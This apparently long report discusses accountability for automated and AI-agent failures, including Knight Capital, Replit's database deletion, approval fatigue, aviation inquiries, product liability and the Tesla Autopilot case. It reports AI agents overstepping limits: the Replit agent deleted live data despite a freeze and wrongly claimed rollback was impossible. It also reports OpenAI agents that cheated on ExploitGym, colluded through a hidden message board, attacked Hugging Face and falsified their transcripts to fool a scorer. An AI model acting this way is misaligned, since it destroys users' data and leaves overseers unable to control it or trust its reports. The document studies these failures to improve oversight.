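On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of about 45 minutes of faulty trading. The fault was in conventional software, not an AI agent, but the software acted without human approval and much faster than people could review its trades. These details come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

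Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In the days before the loss, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, a few at a time. A technician missed one, and nobody checked the work. That server still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once activated that old code. Knight had also moved the function that stopped the old code when an order was complete, so when 212 customer orders reached the server, it kept sending out smaller orders long after the customers' orders were complete. This led to 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second.

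An hourly audit would have started after the trading was over. Senior employees saw large positions building up when the market opened, but the monitoring tool showed only completed trades, had no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. No automated control enforced the $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions were accumulating. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code on those servers too.

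Knight's main problem was that it lacked a control to stop the orders using information its systems already had. Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails about an error that named the old code, but staff did not generally review such messages. Another part of the system had registered that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate check comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no firm-wide capital limit that could automatically block new orders.

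American rules already required brokers to have controls of this kind. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The settlement could not undo the effects on other investors, some of whom had traded at worse prices because of Knight's orders.

### The Replit deletion

Replit is a service that lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 the agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. According to SaaStr, the database held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Most of the details come from Lemkin and his company, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted live data.

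Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. SaaStr reports that he gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze and the warnings were only instructions, and the agent still had direct access to the live database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's conclusion that users could not enforce a freeze on such services.

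The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried one anyway and recovered the data, but he might have lost it for good if he had believed the agent. Lemkin described the agent's claim as a lie. The agent may simply have lacked the information, since SaaStr says it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. In either case, the agent was a poor source on whether its own action could be reversed.

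Masad announced that Replit would separate development databases from those holding live data. SaaStr says the new system confines the agent to development databases by default. This is a stronger control than a warning because it works even if the agent doesn't follow its instructions. Replit also announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything, although SaaStr doubts that this would enforce a freeze.

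### How well people approve actions

Many proposals for preventing harm rely on a person to approve risky actions, but people seem to do this badly when they have to do it often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which asked for permission before running commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

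An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943. In the earlier example of 168 harmful actions a week, a gate that performed like the average tester would let 145 through, compared with about 19 for one that performed like the classifier. The experiment covered only coding, so these figures are not predictions for a hospital.

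The comparison calls for caution because Anthropic sells the product and was explaining why it had made automated checks the default. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own data at risk, so they may have been less careful than people responsible for a live system. The announcement does not report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

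Its data from ordinary use also suggest that people do not examine each command closely. Users approve 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar action, although most of these are probably safe. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. People may pay more attention to a plan because it shows them more of what the agent intends to do, but they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

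Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. The comparison was not randomised, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention after many requests. Automation bias is the different problem of trusting a machine's output too much and overlooking evidence against it. The experiment with the testers does not show how much each contributed. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely too heavily on AI may miss safety information that the AI missed, and may lose the skills to run equipment manually.

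They advise training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a temperature sensor or a voltage reading. For the infusion, the equivalent check would be weighing the patient. A few approvals that include such evidence would probably help a hospital more than a constant stream of requests.

Another option is to let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's earlier study of agent autonomy found that Claude Code users do this more as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. They also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, up from 5%. This approach can work well for code that people can revise before using it. But a user has to interrupt an irreversible action before it takes effect, and Agent A's clinician had only two seconds to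 do so.

### What gates miss

Those who favour audits reply that gates stop only the errors someone foresaw. Knight had a control that rejected orders priced too far from the market, but it did not apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, and all 212 orders were of this kind.

A gate that stops 90% of harmful actions might stop nine kinds completely and miss the tenth every time, rather than stopping 90% of each kind. The 17 harmful actions that get through each week would then have a common cause, and an audit could be the quickest way to find it.

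The operator also cannot know that a gate stops 90% of harmful actions without examining what it lets through. In the example, about 33,450 actions would pass the gate each week, and 17 of them would be harmful. A random sample of 1,000 would contain no harmful actions about 60% of the time. To find them, an auditor would need a much larger sample or some way to narrow the search, such as starting with complaints.

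Approvals need auditing as well. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues that software outside the model should allow or block each action and record the decision, including the version of the policy it applied and any human approval. Aegis already combines such a gate with a record. The article also points out that several permitted steps can together produce an outcome nobody intended. A gate that checks one action at a time could approve every step leading to it.

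Live monitoring can catch some actions that get past a gate, if people respond in time. Infosecurity Magazine describes a test at the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Monitoring detected unusual data leaving the test system, and staff contained the incident within an hour, though that would have been too slow at Knight.

Audits can also reveal which gates are missing. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the software installation could have prevented Knight's loss, and Replit separated its databases after the deletion. Audits can also find weaknesses before an accident. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier with simulated attacks and reported the ones that succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier and had it tested on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version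 caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught.

An audit may miss the most important gap if its scope is too narrow. In October 2011, ten months before its large loss, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to produce live price quotes. Knight changed the controls on that system and added a check of the test data to a list. It did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC criticised Knight for making changes that would only prevent a repeat of the exact same problem.

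Supporters of prevention can answer that Knight lost $7.5 million and still did not fully learn its lesson, and that a hospital's first lesson could come from a patient's death. An organization can learn some of these lessons without the harm if its gate records the actions it blocks and someone investigates why the agent attempted them.

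## Investigating to learn or investigating to hold someone liable

After the overdose, the hospital's most useful witness may be the clinician who approved the rate of 8.0 mg per hour. The action record contains her approval but not what she looked at before giving it. Perhaps she approves dozens of rates a day and has stopped checking the patient's weight used to calculate each one. The hospital would want to know, since its other clinicians may have stopped too. But she would have to admit this to an employer who could dismiss her, and the patient's lawyers might later use her answer in court.

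Some argue that an inquiry should aim only to prevent the next accident and should be separate from any decision about blame, so that people speak freely. Others reply that accountability means little without consequences, which is why Bovens included possible sanctions in his definition. They argue that a company facing no penalty has little reason to explain itself fully or to change. The two sides disagree most about evidence, because each thinks the other's approach would leave more of it hidden.

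### Safety investigations in aviation

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention on civil aviation sets the international rules for investigating aircraft accidents. Under these rules, an investigation's sole objective is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Courts can still hold separate proceedings. Annex 13 also restricts the release of witness statements and cockpit recordings for purposes other than accident investigation, unless the responsible authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones.

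In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them. Title 49 of the U.S. Code (*Transportation*) bars the use of any part of a Board report on an accident, as evidence or otherwise, in a civil action for damages arising from that accident. An injured passenger can still sue the airline or the manufacturer and win, so this protection is much narrower than immunity.

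The ban also leaves the underlying facts available. NTSB investigators write separate factual reports, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) allows in litigation. A related rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) lets investigators cite their factual reports when they testify, but forbids them to use the Board's report for any purpose. Under similar rules, a court in the infusion case could see the six entries and the date of the old weight, but not the investigators' opinion on why the hospital's checks had failed.

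Lawyers who want to use facts from an NTSB investigation have to get them from the right document. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Technology*, one side argued that factual information from an investigation was admissible, but the federal court struck out the Board's report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*.

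Criminal law backs the NTSB's access to wreckage. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who knowingly and without authority conceals or withholds part of a crashed civil aircraft faces up to ten years in prison. Cockpit recordings have more protection from litigants than wreckage does. A court can let a litigant obtain a recording only if a fair trial requires it, and must then restrict who hears it.

A blame-free inquiry can still treat people unequally. Aircraft and engine manufacturers get access to NTSB investigations and routinely comment on the final report, but pilots, or their families after a fatal accident, rarely get the same chance, according to *The impact of NTSB reports in civil litigation*, an article from AOPA, the American pilots' association. A hospital inquiry that consulted the developers and the pump maker but left out the clinician and the patient's family would have the same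 flaw.

The UK has extended the approach to self-driving cars. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents involving these vehicles. Their purpose is to understand and reduce the risks, not to establish blame or liability.

### Proposals for an American AI investigations board

On 18 November 2026, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within CISA to find the causes of major cyber incidents and recommend ways to prevent more. The board could not make or enforce rules, and its reviews would not decide who was liable under civil or criminal law, Infosecurity Magazine reports. A majority of the board would have to approve an investigation before it could start. The board would also have to use published criteria to choose incidents,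 according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

A promise that a board will not assign liability is weaker than the protection for NTSB reports. A lawyer could still read the board's findings to a jury unless a separate rule bans using the report as evidence. Without such a ban, a company's lawyers might advise its engineers to tell the board as little as possible.

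Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, has proposed an independent five-member board instead. It would also lack regulatory powers, but it could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. The board would run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* links the proposal to recent incidents involving models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and describes its target as AI models that escape their test environments and reach live systems.

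Neither board would be likely to investigate the infusion, because both bills are about cyber incidents. The overdose involved an outdated patient weight in a working database, and no intrusion.

### Who takes the blame when a machine acts

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. A machine that keeps learning while in use may act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have foreseen. Blaming either would then be unjust, and the machine cannot take the blame itself. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

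The infusion is not a clear example of this gap, because a careful developer could have foreseen that patient records contain old weights, and a careful hospital could have tested for it. An agent that had learned from months of quick approvals to skip a check, without being told to, would be a closer example.

In practice, someone usually takes the blame, and it may be the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to interpret confusing information.

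The clinician is in a similar position. She gave her approval 41 seconds after Agent B returned the rate. That approval makes it look as though a person decided on the dose, but she may never have seen the weight. If the hospital disciplines her and closes the case, Agent B will keep using old weights.

People who want consequences therefore have to make sure those consequences reach the right party. Liability without fault is one way to do that, because it makes producers pay for harm from defective products even if nobody can show they were careless. It also avoids the difficulty Matthias raised, since it doesn't require anyone to deserve moral blame.

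### Product liability in the EU and the United States

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies liability without fault to software, including AI systems. An injured patient still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so a patient harmed by an older pump would have to rely on the previous rules.

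The directive makes that proof easier to obtain. Once a claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. A court can also presume a defect, or its causal link to the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or the link is likely.

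A developer that refused to hand over Agent B's log could therefore have to prove that the agent was not defective. But a developer that had never logged the weight query would have nothing to withhold. The patient would then probably have to rely on the rule for technically complex cases, which requires more of the claimant. A rule that penalises only withholding could give developers a reason to record less.

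The directive is aimed mainly at manufacturers and others in the supply chain. National rules on negligence or medical liability would generally apply to a hospital that only used the agents.

The CLAIM Act, a proposal by US Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would let people sue developers under federal law when an AI system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful if a person had done it. Agent B's developer might therefore be liable if a human pharmacist would have been negligent in relying on the same outdated weight. The proposal would leave state law in place.

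The CLAIM Act was still a discussion draft on 5 November 2026, when Legal 500's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) assessed its prospects. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027. But President Trump can veto bills, most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats are divided over liability. Johnson's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026) reported in December that House Democrats planned to investigate AI companies and push for new rules, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws.

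### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026). It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

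After a crash, a Tesla compiles a package of data, called a snapshot, that the company can use to reconstruct what the car detected and did. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post investigation by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports that McGee's car sent its snapshot to Tesla almost immediately and then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. Two months later, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data for him but said it was corrupted.

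Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued Tesla and began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla searched its servers using the identifiers for the car's computer and the trip, found no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one. In 2024 the plaintiffs recovered the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. A hacker advising the plaintiffs, known online as greentheonly, objected that this could destroy the evidence. He later found the key data within minutes in a forensic copy, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot in 2019.

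Judge Beth Bloom refused the plaintiffs' request to rule in their favour without a trial, or at least to treat the defect as proven. She wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) that Tesla had possessed the snapshot all along and had negligently failed to find it, but that there was not enough evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld or destroyed it. The plaintiffs also had the data three months before the trial, so their experts had time to use it. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and analysing the data.

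Her reasoning differs from the EU's rule on disclosure. American federal judges usually need to find bad faith before they decide a case against a party for failing to produce evidence. Under the EU directive, the failure alone is enough to create a presumption against the defendant, though the defendant can rebut it.

At the trial, each side used the recovered data to support its own account. A video made from the data showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and then a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, the car would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla's lawyer argued that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road, while the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending.

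In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports awards of $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed.

The appeal is largely about how much of the blame belongs to the driver. *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs argue the jury had enough evidence that the car was defective and that the driver had a misleading picture of Autopilot's safety. In November, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported that Tesla was urging the court to set the verdict aside, arguing that McGee's recklessness had caused the crash. The attorneys general of Florida,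 Alabama and Georgia also want the court to throw out the verdict or, failing that, to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

Tesla's argument resembles the pattern that Elish describes, and Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes blaming the driver as the company's strategy in earlier cases too. But McGee did take his eyes off the road, and the jury assigned him most of the responsibility and Tesla 33%. A court that divides responsibility can recognise a person's mistake without excusing the manufacturer.

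### What each inquiry would ask about the infusion

The two kinds of inquiry would put different questions to the same people.

| Party | To prevent the next overdose | To decide who should pay or face discipline |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | What did the approval screen show you, and how many other requests did you handle that day? | Would a competent clinician have noticed that 8.0 mg per hour was too high? |
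| Hospital | How did an old weight get into a dose calculation, and where else could that happen? | Did you take reasonable care in choosing, setting up and supervising the agents? |
| Developer of Agent B | Why did the agent accept a weight without checking its date, and which other hospitals use this version? | Was the agent defective when you supplied it, and did the defect cause the overdose? |
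| Pump maker | Could the pump have warned someone, or checked the rate against independent data? | Did the pump work as specified, and were its instructions adequate? |

An honest answer that helps investigators learn can be damaging in an investigation into liability. If the developer says that 40 other hospitals use the same version of Agent B, those hospitals can protect their patients straight away, but the same information could also help those patients bring claims.

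Investigators assessing liability might quickly rule out the pump maker, since the pump ran at exactly the rate it received. Investigators trying to improve safety would have reason to keep examining the pump even though it was not at fault, because a warning on it might have prevented the overdose.

However, a safety inquiry doesn't compensate the injured patient. And if it found that the hospital had known about the old weights for a year and done nothing, the investigators could only recommend a repair that the hospital had already chosen not to make.

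### Whether fear of blame suppresses evidence

Denmark's experience is some of the best evidence that people report more incidents when they are protected from punishment. In 2001 the Danish parliament changed the law so that pilots and air traffic controllers could report incidents confidentially and without punishment, with some exceptions. The Global Aviation Information Network, a group of aviation organisations, described the results in *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). Naviair, which runs Denmark's air traffic control, received about 15 reports in the year before its new system started and more than 900 in the first year after.

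Controllers are very unlikely to have started making 60 times as many mistakes, so most such incidents must have gone unreported before. But the new system also made reporting compulsory, and the figures do not show how much of the rise came from that and how much from the protection. The rise also does not prove that flying became safer, because that would depend on what Naviair did with the reports.

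The United States has had a similar system since 1976. Pilots and others report incidents to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Even in aviation, the most generous protection is for near misses, whereas the infusion had already harmed a patient.

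These systems depend on people choosing to speak, but an agent's log does not. The six entries in the infusion record exist whether or not the clinician fears for her job. In Benavides, too, the car sent its snapshot automatically, but Tesla later failed to find it. Fear of liability is more likely to affect what a company decides to log, how long it keeps the data and how hard it searches. Bloom found that Tesla was negligent, so the case does not prove that fear of liability had this effect.

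The lawsuit did bring the data out, but only after years of effort and with the help of an unusually skilled hacker. It could make such evidence easier or harder to obtain in future cases. A person familiar with the case told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data probably affected the verdict significantly, which should encourage other companies to search more carefully. But greentheonly said that Tesla was tightening access to crash data, and that he couldn't extract it after a similar crash today.

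Companies under scrutiny may keep better records and guard them more closely. Legal 500 advises AI companies to catalogue their safety incidents and their responses, because Congress and state regulators may ask about them. It also advises them to review how long they keep documents and which ones legal privilege protects.

A promise not to assign liability may also work less well on companies than on individuals. A developer could lose customers once a safety report became public, even if no court could read it. Companies have also withheld facts from safety regulators. The robotaxi company Cruise, for example, did not mention in a crash report that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

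### Whether liability makes products safer

The evidence that liability improves safety is mixed, and much of it comes from medicine. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello et al., 2020) reviewed 37 studies and found that most showed no significant link between the risk of being sued and the quality of care. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that preventable harm to hospital patients increased after some American states capped damages, which suggests that the threat of larger payments had prevented some of it.

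These findings may not apply to AI developers. Insurance usually pays claims against doctors, who treat one patient at a time. A developer can correct a fault in every hospital with a single update, so a large claim against a developer might prevent much more harm than one against a doctor. It might also discourage the developer from offering medical agents at all, including ones that would make fewer mistakes than people.

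The Tesla appeal has prompted both arguments but hasn't added much evidence. In *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*, Kang (2026) reported that business groups warned the verdict could stifle new products. In *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, Curley (2026) reported that lawyers who represent injured people told the court that liability gives companies an incentive to make safer products. Both groups have a financial interest in the result. Don Slavik, a lawyer with several cases pending against Tesla, told Thadani and Siddiqui that he feared it would take more verdicts for the company to change its conduct.

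### Running both inquiries

This evidence supports protecting information that people volunteer while requiring everyone to hand over machine records. The hospital would first preserve the action record, the pump's own log, and the patient-record entry with the old weight and its date. It would store a hash of each with an outside party and give identical copies to the safety investigators and to anyone entitled to bring a claim. Anyone who concealed or altered these records would face a penalty in either inquiry.

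The safety investigators would then interview the clinician, and neither the hospital's disciplinary panel nor a court could use what she told them. As in American aircraft investigations, they would write a factual report that courts could use and a separate analysis with recommendations, which would be inadmissible. The interview would stay protected, but the patient's lawyers could still question the clinician under oath, and she could not use that protection to avoid giving evidence.

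A hospital cannot protect clinicians' interviews with investigators on its own, because its promise of confidentiality does not bind a court. Legislation has to provide the protection and define its exceptions narrowly. If investigators could hand over an interview whenever they thought someone had been careless, a clinician could not know beforehand whether it was safe to talk. An exception limited to deliberate harm or falsified records would leave her in much less doubt.

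Even if the analysis were strictly banned from court, the patient's lawyers could read the published report, learn that Agent B never checked the dates of weights, and ask the developer for documents about that. Some of the developer's engineers might therefore remain guarded. But if the analysis were kept secret, the other hospitals that use the agent could not learn from it.

The line between fact and analysis can also be harder to draw for an agent than for an aircraft part. The time of a tool call is a fact, but an explanation of why the agent failed to ask for a date may rest on rerunning the model under similar conditions, which the investigators have to choose. The law would need to specify whether such a reconstruction belongs in the factual report. If it does, the other parties should receive the data and software behind it so that they can test it themselves.

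Both inquiries also need the same equipment, and a test for one could damage it before anyone from the other has examined it. Switching on the pump might overwrite its memory, as greentheonly feared would happen with the Autopilot computer. The investigators and the parties' experts could agree on a procedure and make a forensic copy together before anyone runs a test. The hospital would also have to stop both developers from updating their agents until someone had saved the versions running at 10:02 that morning.

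## Whether the record can be trusted and the cause found in it

Both inquiries into the infusion would rely on the same six entries. The entries would have to be true, and someone would have to find the cause of the overdose in them. A person could read this record in a few minutes and check most of it against the pump and the patient-record system. But agents can produce records too long for anyone to read, and some agents have falsified parts of theirs. Investigators faced both problems after OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack is unusually well documented because OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' records.

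### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. In early July, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each task gives an agent a target program with a known vulnerability, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way, and most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had impossible tasks.

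Some of the agents found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared system for installing software, and about 1,200 came to use it as a message board. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents worked out within hours how to generate the flags. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the flags the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

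Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, the day after an internal alert. The company later acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

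### The terms of the investigation

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, to OpenAI's offices. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, joined them under contract. The three spent six days there over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000 by METR's estimate.

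They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they in use or only being tested?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the key actions, and in what order?
4. What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did the agents take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did ExploitGym itself contribute to the behaviour?

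OpenAI had asked for the last one. The agreement excluded whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own inquiry and planned repairs. OpenAI limited the scope to events from 26 June to 13 July. That left out the unsanctioned message boards that agents had used in training since May and their continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

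So the investigators could establish in detail what the agents did, but not why OpenAI had failed to stop them. If a hospital agreed to similar terms after an overdose, outsiders could examine both agents thoroughly and still never ask who had approved them for use on patients.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version. In return, METR could describe the terms of its access and say whether important material was missing. METR states at the start of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. Readers cannot check this themselves, but METR had seen the material.

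METR did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It says this affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and editing, but it stands by its substantive conclusions.

OpenAI published its own report the same day. METR had not seen that report beforehand and did not check it. Forlini notes that it leaves out the prompt OpenAI gave the agents. METR does report that the instructions clearly told the agents to use only the specified vulnerability.

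### What the investigators had to work with

The three investigators eventually had about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's run and including its chain of thought, the text a model generates as it works through a problem. They also had 1.2 million entries from the main message board. Most were fragments of files, and all the entries together made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

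Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because an agent's working environment was sometimes reset, which wiped the recent part of its transcript. The investigators also had no access to the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. The investigators therefore could not test a suspected cause by rerunning the model with one circumstance changed.

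The transcripts also had no times for individual actions. METR reconstructed them by finding moments when an agent had learned the time from another system, then estimating the times in between. To test the method, it hid known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The known times tend to cluster, so the test favours stretches where times are easier to estimate.

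Such errors matter little in an attack that lasted days. But in the infusion, the pump started two seconds after the clinician's approval. With an error of 12 seconds, an auditor could not tell whether the approval came first.

### Testing whether the record was complete

To find out how much was missing, METR took 100 random messages from the board, leaving out files, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages. For another six, it found the agent that had probably written the message, or written a script that sent it, but not the action itself. It could not trace the remaining message at all.

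METR concludes that the agents in its set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of it. The second figure is lower because an agent in the set can have part of its transcript missing. Finding one untraced message in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true untraced share of about 5%, or around 3,000 messages.

The test also starts from the board, so it cannot reveal agents that communicated only elsewhere. Those agents would be missing from the transcripts too, because OpenAI chose most of them by searching for the board's name. METR knows that agents used other channels. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the messages exchanged through the software-installation system. That is consistent with METR's understanding, but METR did not check the estimate carefully.

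Someone could also have changed the board before the investigators saw it. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it, and OpenAI copied it on 20 July. METR saw agents try to delete or edit messages but saw none succeed. However, it had no transcripts from after 13 July, when success would have been easier.

### How later visits changed the findings

On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts that it had selected, then about 200 more. The full copy of the board arrived late on the last day. The investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

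On the second visit, the investigators ran an earlier version of the tracing test on these 285 or so transcripts. Of the 100 messages they sampled, 15 were about the attack on Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of those to their source. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and traced six. Using a larger sample, it estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators had been studying the attack with most of the evidence missing, and the amount missing could be estimated only because they had a second record to compare with the first.

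OpenAI then invited the investigators back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. The new material corrected some basic misunderstandings. The investigators had taken "PHASEONE", a term that appeared on the board, for a phase of one of the agents' projects. It was actually the name of an agent, usually one that had sent hundreds of assignments to others. The investigators also learned that some agents had succeeded in falsifying their transcripts.

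METR had been willing to publish earlier and state clearly what was missing. Its best findings therefore depended on OpenAI choosing to provide more, which the agreed terms do not seem to have required.

### Falsified entries

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained falsified tool calls, where the transcript showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the cases that METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. When they gave a reason, it was always to fool the scorer, not people.

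The 96 cases are a minimum. METR's first automated search for deception missed the falsifications, and the later search that found these 96 missed several others that investigators found by other means. METR argues that if agents had gone from small tests to falsifying records on a large scale, it would have found cases in between. This seems reasonable, especially because setting up a falsification left traces in the transcript. But METR acknowledges that a sufficiently good falsification might leave no traces.

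Hash chaining would not have exposed these entries, because they were false when they were written. The source of the information matters more. Some agents edited or deleted logs inside their own working environment, although they correctly noted in their reasoning that these were not the authoritative copies. METR found no case in which an agent altered the transcripts that OpenAI kept elsewhere. Storing the record out of the agents' reach therefore seems to have prevented them from altering it, but some of its content still came from an environment they could manipulate.

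### When AI systems read the record

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Even if the average were only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript. Reading the whole set would take 65,000 hours, more than 30 years of full-time work.

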